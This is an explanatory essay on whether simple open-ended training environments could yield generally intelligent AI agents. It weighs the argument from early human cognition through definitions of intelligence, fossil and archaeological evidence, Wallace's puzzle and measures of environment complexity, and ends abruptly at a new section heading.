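# Can Simple Open-Ended Environments Produce General Intelligence? The Argument from Early Human Cognition

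## The argument and its premises

For most of the history of *Homo sapiens*, people lived in small groups, hunted and gathered their food, and dealt with stone, plants, animals, weather and one another. Their descendants, with much the same brains, invented writing, proved theorems and built aircraft. Some people conclude that if such a simple world could produce minds capable of mathematics, a computer program could also become generally intelligent in a simple simulated world, provided that the program kept encountering new problems there. It would not have to read the internet first.

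That last point matters in practice because today's strongest AI systems begin by learning from an enormous quantity of human writing. If the argument is sound, some other kind of experience could replace that writing. If the argument fails, human writing, or something equally rich, may be what makes those systems general.

### Agents, rewards and generalisation

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a foraging human, a robot, or a program playing the computer game Snake. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations and feedback from. In machine learning, the environment is a program. The Snake game, for example, works out the result of each move and shows the agent the new screen. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, such as one point for each piece of food the snake eats.

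Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. The agent tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it so that the actions that led to more reward become more probable. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, give the standard target, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

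Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all the ways an episode might go, and γ is a number no greater than 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for knowledge or understanding. If an agent trained this way learns something about its world, it does so because that knowledge helped raise its total reward.

Pretraining is a model's first training stage, in which it learns to predict a very large body of human-made text or other data. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards. In *GlyphBench*, for example, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that had already learned from text and trained it further on 100 simple games. The argument from early humans is about agents trained from scratch, which start from random initial settings and get no human text or demonstrations.

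An agent generalises when it does well on cases it did not meet in training. It might handle a new level of a familiar game, or practice at one kind of task might improve its performance at another, which researchers call transfer. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the first with unfamiliar layouts of the same 100 games and the second with reasoning problems from outside the collection. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building worlds with different rules. The performance of today's language agents often collapses when the rules change, so an agent can master every level of one game and still be no use at the next.

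General intelligence here means the capacity to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including kinds never met during training. Jiang and colleagues avoid having to say how wide the range must be by defining generality as a comparison between models on a fixed set of tasks, each with a minimum standard. Model A is more general than model B if A reaches the standard on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every other task where B reaches it. Their default set is the tasks that humans engage in, would engage in or would benefit from. The phrase "would engage in" matters for early humans, since a forager who never saw an equation may still have been able to learn algebra.

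Finally, an open-ended environment is one that keeps producing tasks that are new to the learner and still learnable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that such environments are useful because an agent in a fixed environment improves until training converges and then stops learning. Making tasks harder does not help by itself because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, an agent gets little useful experience from challenges far beyond its abilities. Even a steady supply of new, learnable material may not be enough. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) observe that an agent could keep producing new, learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything.

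### The argument in four premises

No author sets the argument out step by step, so the version here is reconstructed from scattered statements by people who find it persuasive and by critics who describe it.

1. Early *Homo sapiens* already had general intelligence.
2. The environment that produced this intelligence was simple and limited.
3. That environment produced it, by selection or by learning, without the help of some ingredient that a training run lacks.
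4. A training environment can match the early human environment in the respects that mattered.

Conclusion: a simple open-ended environment can suffice to make an artificial agent generally intelligent.

Premise 1 links the later achievements to the early setting. If human brains had changed greatly after people took up farming and built cities, calculus would be weak evidence of what a foraging life can produce. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, relied on something like this premise in a public dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun held that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis answered that people had invented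 chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering".

LeCun's point weakens premise 1 only slightly. A mind can be competent at a very wide range of tasks and still be worse than a machine at most of them, and Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But Hassabis's reply assumes, as premise 1 requires, that achievements such as chess and aircraft can be credited to the forager's brain. The people who invented them had inherited thousands of years of other people's inventions, so that assumption needs a further argument.

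Unlike the other premises, premise 2 does not appear in the best-known related ideas. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) summarises this hypothesis as allowing a simple reward but requiring a sufficiently complex environment. A supporter of the hypothesis could therefore reject premise 2. The other three premises would still support the conclusion that some environment can make an artificial agent generally intelligent, but that environment might have to be as rich as a whole continent, with competing animals and relatives who talk to each other.

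Premise 3 has the most careful defence. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) compared two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, such as memory, planning and attention, and then have to fit dozens of them together. On the other route, they build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much as possible by itself: the design of the network, the learning procedure and the training environments. Clune gave two reasons for taking the second route seriously. The first is that learned solutions have repeatedly displaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision. The second is that it is the only route we know can work, because Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process, produced the human mind from the simplest replicators. Clune called this an existence proof, meaning an actual instance that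 shows something is possible.

The existence proof is hard to resist as far as it goes, since general intelligence exists and a process without foresight led to it. But in Clune's argument the algorithm is simple, and the environment may not be. Clune wrote that evolution "was paired with the correct conditions", which could have been simple or complicated, common or rare. Clune also considered the automatic generation of effective learning environments the hardest and least understood part of the programme. The existence proof therefore supports the version of premise 3 in which selection produces the intelligence, but neither strengthens nor weakens premises 2 and 4. What an existence proof supports also depends on how the instance is described. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, also call evolution an existence proof, but for the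 claim that novelty can continue over long periods by recombining reusable parts.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) gives the environment still more credit. It treats the environment as the curriculum that sets the upper bound of artificial general intelligence, and says harder environments directly caused the recent move from reactive agents to agents that plan and deliberate. This is weak support for premise 3, because human engineers added the search and planning procedures after harder benchmarks showed what their agents lacked. An agent trained from scratch in a simple world has no engineers to do this, so its training procedure would have to.

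Premise 4 depends on what "in the respects that mattered" covers. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017) starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which its author reads broadly as ruling out learning without built-in bias. Any finite set of observations can be extended in endlessly many ways, so a learner must favour some of them. The article concludes that general AI is out of reach unless agents' abilities and environments are aligned with those of humans. If so, the respects that mattered may include hands, eyes and the structure of the tasks people perform, and a grid of coloured squares will not match them.

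Engineers have kept trying to build better environments. Clune suggested searching a space that includes any type of environment, with a neural network simulating whichever world the search picks. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an initial step in that direction, in which an agent for virtual worlds practised in generated urban scenes and was then tested in generated natural ones. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes worlds written as code, which can grow in number and difficulty alongside the agents that practise in them. Its agents are pretrained, however. Their progress shows that a good environment can improve a mind that has already learned from human data, but premise 4 requires an environment that works without that data.

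Much of the appeal of premises 3 and 4 comes from the intuition that, because humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment to encourage it, a suitable environment cannot be very hard to find. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described this intuition in 2020 in order to question it, and his reasons affect how strong a conclusion the premises can support.

Two objections dominate the debate. The first is that human ability comes from accumulated culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations. This challenges premises 1 and 3 because, on this view, early brains were not generally capable by themselves, and culture is the ingredient that a training run lacks. The second objection is that early human life was not simple. This challenges premise 2 and also makes premise 4 harder to defend, since a richer environment is harder to match.

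### Three strengths of the conclusion

The conclusion says that a simple open-ended environment "can suffice", and people who agree on those words may mean quite different things by them.

- Possible in principle: there is at least one simple open-ended environment, and at least one way of training in it, that would produce a generally intelligent agent.
- Likely with ordinary training methods: if developers build a reasonable environment of this kind and apply something like present-day reinforcement learning, they will probably get a generally intelligent agent. In Ngo's terms, such environments would offer easy paths.
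- Cheaper than learning from human text: this way of producing general intelligence would cost less, in computation and effort, than pretraining on what people have written.

If all four premises are true, they establish that simple open-ended environments can produce general intelligence, but not that they are likely to. Establishing likelihood would require a stronger premise 3, that environments like the early human one usually produce general intelligence. The current premise is only that one of them did. The claim about cost depends on a comparison of two costs, and no premise includes either.

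Suppose that life arises on a billion planets much like Earth and that general intelligence evolves on exactly one of them. When that planet's inhabitants look into their past, they find that an unintelligent process in a modest environment produced them. Now suppose that intelligence evolves on all billion planets. The inhabitants of any one of them find the same thing. They cannot tell from their own existence which case they are in, although the odds differ by a factor of a billion. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone there to observe them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised it in 2012, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, against the older argument that human engineers should be able to create human-level AI because blind evolution created humans. They pointed out that observers will find that intelligent life arose on their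 planet however hard it is for such life to evolve. Clune's existence proof survives this objection because it needs only one success, but a forecast that ordinary training will probably work is still open to it.

Another reason for caution about likelihood is that reinforcement learning agents train on their own experience. A mediocre habit that earns some reward tends to generate more experience that reinforces it, so the agent may never find a better alternative. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a persistent problem in reinforcement learning. Evolution could in principle get stuck in the same way, but a lineage that did would not have produced anyone to study the question, so our existence does not show that getting stuck is rare.

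Evolution illustrates how a method can be certain to work and still require an enormous amount of computation. Clune concedes, in the same passage as the existence proof, that natural evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation". The Alignment Forum's entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites an estimate by Shulman and Bostrom that computers would need more than a century of Moore's Law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in the number of components on a chip, to match the computation that went into the evolution of intelligence. With a doubling every two years, a century multiplies computing power by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.

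The estimate does not show that training in simple environments must take a lot of computation. Evolution had to produce cells, bodies and nervous systems, and a developer can skip most of that. Clune calls it an open scientific question how to abstract what made evolution succeed so that it fits within the computation available in the coming years. But the claim compares this training with training on human text, which starts with a large advantage because people have already done the work of writing the text down. When Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in 2022, models that learned from existing data could draw on an effectively infinite supply from the web, while reinforcement learning was still largely confined to toy simulations and narrow applications.

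## Whether early humans were already generally intelligent

Suppose a forager living in southern Africa 100,000 years ago could make fire, track an antelope for most of a day and tell an edible root from a similar-looking poisonous one. She could not count beyond three or four, because nobody around her had words for larger numbers. A chess program, by contrast, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Premise 1 requires the forager to be generally intelligent and the program not to be. Most people would readily agree, but three well-known definitions of general intelligence lead to quite different kinds of answer.

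### Three definitions

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed dozens of published definitions and found a common core: intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number. Legg and Hutter treat the agent, π, as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they do not need the discount γ. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of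 the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made across a wide range of environments but rejects that justification.

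Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does badly on this measure. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward outside chess. A very simple learner would score higher by keeping a table of which action has worked best after each observation and following it nine times out of ten.

The forager would surely beat Deep Blue too, but the formula sets no score at which an agent qualifies as generally intelligent, and she would lose points for not counting. Imagine a lever that gives a reward on every seventh pull. A very short program can describe this environment, so the formula gives it a lot of weight. An accountant would spot the pattern after a few rounds, the forager might take much longer, and a simple program that looked for repeating cycles could beat them both. Legg and Hutter did not know how well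 any human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better. Calculation cannot settle the question, because no program can compute K exactly, and the ranking of two agents can depend on which reference computer the theorist uses to measure complexity.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to placing all minds on one absolute scale and proposed measuring machines against the range of tasks that matter to humans. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from anything it had encountered before.

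On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of general intelligence, because developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program, whose skill reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

The forager does much better on Chollet's account. Drawing on developmental psychology, he holds that people are born with a few basic expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, geometry and small numbers. If so, a forager who cannot count past four started with the same expectations as every infant, and she can't count further because she lacks experience with larger numbers. To find out how efficiently she learns, someone would have to teach her arithmetic and see how long it took.

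Chollet thinks human generality is limited. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a plane, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb. They can hardly cope with four-dimensional puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

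In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that what matters is thinking, which he defines as any process that can create explanations. Because any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, he concludes that human brains can think whatever an artificial general intelligence could, given enough time and memory. A *Physics Today* review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes its theme as the unlimited problem-solving ability of explanation-seeking reason.

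General intelligence requires both universal hardware, which a chess computer also has, and a program that creates explanations. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to lines of play that lead to a win. Such a program cannot decide to lose, play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game.

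The forager qualifies without knowing any numbers. Somebody taught her to make fire, and Deutsch argues that nobody can copy a new procedure that complex without guessing what each step is for. Making such guesses and rejecting the wrong ones is already thinking. But the claim about copying is open to doubt, because people often follow recipes without knowing why a particular instruction is there, and a learner who understands half of a procedure and copies the rest can still light a fire.

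### Capacity and achievement

A mind's capacity is what it could learn to do given the right experience, while its achievement is what it does with the experience it has had. Premise 1 and Deutsch's definition are both about capacity, so Deutsch can call prehistoric humans "barely people" while insisting that nothing was wrong with their brains. Chollet's definition explicitly corrects for experience. Legg and Hutter's formula does not, because it scores an agent together with whatever it already knows. A forager and an accountant with the same capacity would be different agents with different scores.

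The distinction protects premise 1 from an unfair objection, but it also makes the premise harder to test. If failing to count is no evidence against the forager's capacity, a sceptic may reasonably ask what would be. When the conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast turned to people who cannot manage a simple reading task, Deutsch replied that if they made up 24 per cent of the population, the cause was "definitely not hardware". Anyone can explain away any missing achievement this way. The case for early capacity therefore needs positive evidence from genes, ancient skulls and what living people can do.

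### Skulls, genes and living descendants

*Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition*, a paper from March 2026, dates the earliest fossils of the *Homo sapiens* lineage to about 286,000 years ago in northern Africa, 259,000 in southern Africa and possibly 233,000 in eastern Africa, with error ranges of 22,000 to 35,000 years. For the northern fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* gives a brain volume of about 1,400 millilitres. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* places the brains there within the range of people alive today.

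Brain size is therefore no obstacle to premise 1, but brain shape might be. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used CT scans to make virtual casts of the inside of 20 fossil skulls and compared them with present-day skulls. The early braincases were long and rather flat, and only fossils younger than about 35,000 years had the round shape that people have now. The rounding partly reflects an enlarged parietal region, towards the top and back of the head. One part of that region, the precuneus, is active when people remember the past, plan or imagine. Science News' *Human brains rounded into shape over 200,000 years or more* reports the suggestion that the change reorganised the brain by around 50,000 years ago and so allowed art to flourish. On that reading, foragers 100,000 years ago had full-sized brains but lacked the organisation that made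 this art possible.

The evidence for this is thin. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old and all the later ones are between 36,000 and 8,000 years old, so round brains could have become common at almost any point in the 79,000 years between the two groups. No one has established what effect the change in shape had on thinking, either. In American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011), the archaeologist John Shea warned against explaining ancient behaviour by skull form until researchers know how particular differences in bone relate to particular behaviours.

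Living people also provide evidence. If every population on Earth has some ability, the simplest explanation is that their last common ancestors had it too, or at least had its biological basis. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, used this reasoning to date language. They collected 15 genetic studies of when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from everybody else, which they took to be the earliest split among living humans. The studies' date ranges together span 210,000 to 53,000 years ago, and Miyagawa and colleagues settled on about 135,000, give or take 20,000. Because all the descendants have full language, and the world's 7,000 or so languages have strikingly similar structures, they concluded that the capacity for language is at least as old as the split.

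The same reasoning applies to reading, algebra and engineering, because children from societies that recently lived by foraging learn these things when they get schooling. David Unaipon was born in 1872 on a mission in South Australia to Aboriginal parents from the lower Murray River, whose people had lived by hunting, gathering and fishing. By 1909 he had patented an improved handpiece for shearing sheep. According to Shea, people reached Australia at least 42,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. One inventor proves little about a whole population, but Shea points out that generations of anthropologists searched the world for a people with biologically limited abilities and never found one.

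Populations continued to exchange genes after they separated, contrary to what this reasoning assumes. A useful mutation that arose 70,000 years ago could therefore have spread to everyone alive today, although their common ancestors lacked it. Even the Khoe-San have many genes from other populations. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, a study of 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago, reports that present-day Khoe-San retain at most 80 per cent of the ancient southern African ancestry.

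But the same research also supports premise 1. Science News' *Ancient southern Africans took genetic evolution in a new direction* describes a population that evolved largely independently from around 300,000 years ago until the last few millennia. A mutation that arose elsewhere after the separation would have had little chance of reaching it, yet foragers in the region wore beads and painted on rock long before the isolation ended. So the capacity for this behavior is either extremely old or evolved more than once. Both dates for the separation, 135,000 and 300,000 years ago, are earlier than the forager's lifetime.

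### The late arrival of art and complex tools

The archaeological record looks much less favourable. Archaeologists use "behavioural modernity" for the cultural traits that are unique to recent *Homo sapiens*, or far more developed in them than in relatives such as the Neanderthals. Lists of these traits usually include art, ritual, fishing, traps and projectile weapons. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the accepted view for a long time was that they had all appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The palaeontologist Nick Longrich writes in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* that human tools were little better than those of Neanderthals for 200,000 years or more, before bows, spear-throwers, fishhooks, sewing needles, cave paintings and carved figures appeared.

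Some researchers gave this "revolution" a biological cause. If they are right, the forager of 100,000 years ago lived before the human mind had fully evolved. The archaeologist Richard Klein suggested a variant of *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech, as one candidate. This became much less plausible when geneticists found the same variant in Neanderthal DNA.

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew drew attention to an even longer delay, which he called the sapient paradox. People were already genetically much like us when they spread out of Africa some 60,000 years ago, yet permanent villages, farming, writing, money and states all appeared in roughly the last 10,000 years. If people already had the necessary biology, why did these developments take so long?

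The paradox weakens the argument from late achievement, though it sounds like an objection to premise 1. Hardly anyone thinks that people 30,000 years ago lacked the mental capacity for village life, yet villages didn't appear for another 20,000 years. If a delay that long is compatible with full capacity, the late arrival of fishhooks and cave paintings is poor evidence that earlier people lacked that capacity.

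Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against the supposed revolution in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They identified African examples of modern behaviours, including blades, bone tools, pigment, fishing and long-distance exchange, that were tens of thousands of years older than the European ones. These examples came from sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people had developed the behaviours gradually in Africa and later carried them elsewhere. The change looked sudden because archaeologists had started in Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late.

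Many dated finds support them. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa were processing ochre, a mineral pigment, 100,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found engraved ochre there about 77,000 years old and an abstract drawing about 73,000 years old. Pierced shell ornaments from the Grotte des Pigeons in Morocco are 82,000 years old, according to Hominides' *Découverte coquillages percés au Maroc* (2007). By 48,000 years ago, people in Sri Lanka were making arrow points and beads, according to Hominides' *Flèches et culture il y a 48 000 ans* (2020). In Africa, *Homo sapiens* also mixed sticky materials with ochre to make glue for attaching stone tools to handles. *Ochre-based compound adhesives at the Mousterian type-site document complex cognition* notes that some researchers consider such recipes evidence of planning and reasoning by analogy.

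Shea wanted to drop the idea of behavioural modernity altogether. While excavating 195,000-year-old sites in Ethiopia's Omo valley, Shea, who also makes stone tools, saw nothing primitive in the tools, whose makers had worked many kinds of rock with skill. Shea then compared eastern African sites from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago, recording which of five basic techniques for working stone appeared at each. If minds had improved over that time, new techniques should have accumulated or arrived in a burst. Shea instead found wide variation throughout.

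Shea's argument that simple tools do not imply simple minds is stronger than the comparison itself. People today sometimes strike flakes from river pebbles, and the results can be indistinguishable from tools made by *Homo habilis*, a much earlier relative with a smaller brain. But if very different minds can make the same tools, similar tools cannot show that two minds were equal.

Recent archaeology has made artefacts look like an even less reliable guide to brains. Neanderthals and then *Homo sapiens* left very similar traces at a site in Turkey, according to Hominides' *Turquie : Néandertal et Homo sapiens passent, les traditions demeurent* (2026). *Stone Age Souvenirs and Memory* (November 2026) describes more than 200 very old handaxes from a valley in Israel. The makers of about ten had chosen awkward lumps of flint containing a fossil or other odd feature, and left that feature in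 the middle of the tool's face. Archaeologists usually regard keeping mementos as a late habit of modern humans. If these handaxes were mementos, the habit could be hundreds of thousands of years old, but nobody has tested that idea.

Few researchers still defend the old idea of a revolution in human behaviour. *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage*, a November 2025 study of a site in Lesotho, calls the suite of "modern behaviours" largely discredited. Something may still have changed, though. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, from March 2026, traces very small stone tools from eastern Africa across southern Asia to the Australian landmass, where they appear about 50,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* had reached Eurasia much earlier, but most non-African ancestry today comes from this later spread. The paper argues that the later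 people's advantage needs a compelling explanation. They may have had better brains, but better tools or larger groups would also fit the evidence.

Those who believe that early capacity was complete still have to explain the delay. Longrich's explanation is that more people in closer contact invent more and remember more, which fits the wider view that complex skills depend on knowledge accumulated over generations. Deutsch argues that early societies preserved their traditions by suppressing novelty in children so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. Deutsch offers no archaeological evidence of this suppression, and the African record fits it badly. Modern-looking behaviours appear there at a few sites for a few thousand years and then vanish, which suggests that people did invent things and later lost them.

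A general capacity can go almost unused for a very long time. So a population of artificial agents could in principle become generally intelligent in a simulated world and still do nothing there that its developers would recognise as a sign of general intelligence.

### Wallace's puzzle

The more firmly one believes premise 1, the stranger it seems that evolution produced such a brain. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, saw this difficulty early. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks recounts an 1864 lecture in which Wallace argued that tools, weapons and clothing had largely shielded the human body from natural selection, while the mind kept advancing. By 1870 Wallace no longer believed that selection could explain the mind. He had spent years among the peoples of the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, whose brains were nearly as large as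 those of educated Europeans, but he thought, rather condescendingly, that their way of life required little more intelligence than an ape's. Because selection can favour only what is useful at the time, he concluded that it could not have given them a brain capable of philosophy, and that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

Few biologists accepted Wallace's conclusion, but the puzzle he raised threatens the argument about simple environments. If foragers had no use for general intelligence, either they lacked it, which contradicts premise 1, or something other than their way of life produced it, which contradicts premise 3.

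The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker answered Wallace in a 2010 paper on "the cognitive niche", a term he took from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. He argued in part that Wallace underestimated how much thought foraging takes. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, speed, armour and concealment, and these defences change only as fast as evolution allows. People can find ways round them within a lifetime, by building traps, driving game together or processing poisonous plants until they are safe to eat. This requires some understanding of objects, forces, substances and other people's intentions. Language makes each discovery more valuable, because people can share it or trade it.

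That explains why foragers could reason about antelopes, but not why their descendants could do calculus, which Pinker attributes to metaphor. People can apply the ideas they use for physical and social problems to abstract subjects, and can combine them in new ways. In everyday speech, for example, a meeting *moves* from Monday to Tuesday, and an argument *forces* someone to a conclusion. On this account, abstract thought reuses older abilities, so natural selection never had to favour mathematical ability.

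Pinker's account of foraging is convincing, and the forager's tracking and knowledge of roots fit it well. The appeal to metaphor is more speculative. Common phrases show that people talk about time in terms of space, but not that a mathematician reasons about abstract quantities with abilities once used to find paths. They also don't show how much teaching and notation people need before reusing those abilities becomes useful.

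Chollet reaches a similar conclusion by comparing minds with bodies. Evolution shaped the human body roughly for running on the savanna, and people have since used it to climb Everest and play basketball. Selection for adaptability made the body capable of more than its original surroundings required, and Chollet thinks the same happened with the mind. Deutsch argues that since almost nobody in prehistory benefited from innovation, the brain must have evolved to preserve cultural knowledge. In his view, copying that knowledge took creativity, which is general by nature. These explanations differ on what selection favoured, but any of them would solve Wallace's puzzle, because each shows how a brain can evolve for an ordinary use and turn out to be good for much more.

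### How secure the premise is

Under Deutsch's definition, premise 1 is very probably true. Even if Deutsch's argument from imitation fails, the evidence for ancient language supports the premise, since people with language can ask each other questions and explain things. But this confidence has to rest on inference, because Deutsch offers no test for thinking and suspects that testing for it would do harm.

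Of the three, Chollet's definition comes closest to treating general intelligence as the capacity to become competent at a wide range of tasks. On his definition, the premise that early humans were already generally intelligent is well supported but not certain. A mutation or a change in brain shape after 100,000 years ago might have made people faster learners, and we can't rule that out from the fossils found so far. But Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, so if such a change occurred, the forager was still generally intelligent, though somewhat less so than we are.

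Legg and Hutter's definition gives premise 1 the least support. The forager scores higher than Deep Blue, but nobody knows her score, and the definition sets no threshold for general intelligence. She also scores lower than she otherwise would because nobody taught her arithmetic. A modern engineer might not score very highly either, so someone who adopts this definition has little reason to treat humans, early or recent, as the standard for general intelligence.

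The argument does not depend on the date of 100,000 years ago. It would work nearly as well with a forager from 35,000 years ago, who also lived without writing and dealt with stone, plants, animals and small groups of people. By then the human braincase had its present shape. Overturning premise 1 under Deutsch's or Chollet's definition would require showing that the decisive change in the brain came with farming or writing. Children whose families took up farming and writing only recently can do algebra, which is strong evidence that it did not.

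## What makes an environment simple, rich or open-ended

People who call the early human environment simple, as premise 2 does, may mean any of three things. They may mean that a full description of how it worked would be short. They may mean that an agent could reach only a few situations and would soon have met them all. Or they may mean that earning the reward took little skill.

Noughts and crosses is simple in all three ways. Its rules take a few sentences, its players can reach only a few thousand positions, and a child can learn never to lose. Most environments are simple in one way and not in another. Here are the board game Go, the building and survival game Minecraft, and a stretch of East African savannah:

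| | Short rules? | Few reachable situations? | Little skill needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes. They fit on a page. | No. There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. | Not against a good opponent. |
| Minecraft | No. The program defines hundreds of kinds of block and item, and how they interact. | No. A world is about 60 million blocks across, and players can change nearly all of it. | It depends on the reward a developer chooses. Chopping down a tree is easy. Getting a diamond takes a chain of steps, most of which need a tool from an earlier one. |
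| Savannah | Nobody knows. The laws of physics may be short, but a list of what each plant, animal and person does would not be. | No. | People had to stay alive and raise children. Researchers disagree about how much skill that took. |

Go has by far the shortest rules of the three, and more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet training on Go produces only a Go player. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself, but DeepMind still had to train separate networks for chess and shogi. Go's many positions all pose the same kind of problem, which is where to put the next stone. The number of situations in an environment is therefore a poor measure of how varied its problems are.

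Short rules can still leave a great deal to learn. According to standard information theory, running a fixed program cannot add meaningful information, so AlphaZero's large network should contain hardly more than the rules of Go and the training procedure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is mistaken because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that learner. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a very short rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and shapes called gliders emerge, travel across the grid and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate every cell and ignore the gliders, but a limited one predicts better by learning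 how gliders behave. High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular other task, as the paper notes, and Go is a good example.

### Adding rounds, tasks or worlds

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* breaks an environment into six parts, written (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y). In Snake they are:

- S, the states: every possible arrangement of snake and food.
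- A, the actions: turn left, turn right or go straight on.
- T, the transitions: the rule that works out the next arrangement from the present one and the chosen action.
- O, the observations: the screens the agent might see.
- Ω, the observation interface: the rule that turns an arrangement into a screen.
- Y, the feedback signals: points, and the signal that the game is over.

A task adds a goal, any constraints, a starting position and a way to check success. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, did and received at each step of one attempt.

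A developer can give a Snake agent more experience by adding trajectories, tasks or environments. Adding trajectories means playing more rounds of ordinary Snake, perhaps another million, which makes the agent better at what it already does. Adding tasks means keeping the rules but changing the aim or the starting position, such as asking the agent to eat ten pieces of food without entering the left half of the board. Adding environments means changing the rules. The snake might reappear on the opposite side when it leaves the board, the food might run away, or the agent might see only the squares near the snake's head. An agent that meets many such environments cannot rely on one fixed strategy and has to work out the rules as it plays.

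The same paper proposes a test for whether a world is new. Two versions of Snake in different programming languages count as one environment if no way of playing could reveal a difference. The distance between two environments is the largest difference that any way of playing would reveal in what the agent sees and receives. The test identifies worlds that only appear new, but the distance is a doubtful measure of how new a world is. If one version of Snake draws the food in red and the other in blue, every record of play from the first differs from every record from the second. By total variation, a common measure of such differences, the two games are as far apart as any two games can be, although the color would hardly matter to a human player.

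*Autoverse* (Earle and Togelius, 2024) generates new game environments automatically. Each game consists of rules that replace one small pattern of tiles with another. The system starts from a maze game with three rules and four kinds of tile, then randomly alters the rules, rewards and layouts. For example, a new rule could turn a wall into food whenever the player walks up to it, so the best strategy would be to eat the walls. The system keeps the games in which a search program takes longest to find the best play. Most of the games that evolved this way were chaotic, with most of the board changing at every step. Earle and Togelius suggest that such games score well partly because the search program rarely reaches the same position twice. Selecting only for difficulty can therefore produce many games that are close to random noise.

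### New and still learnable

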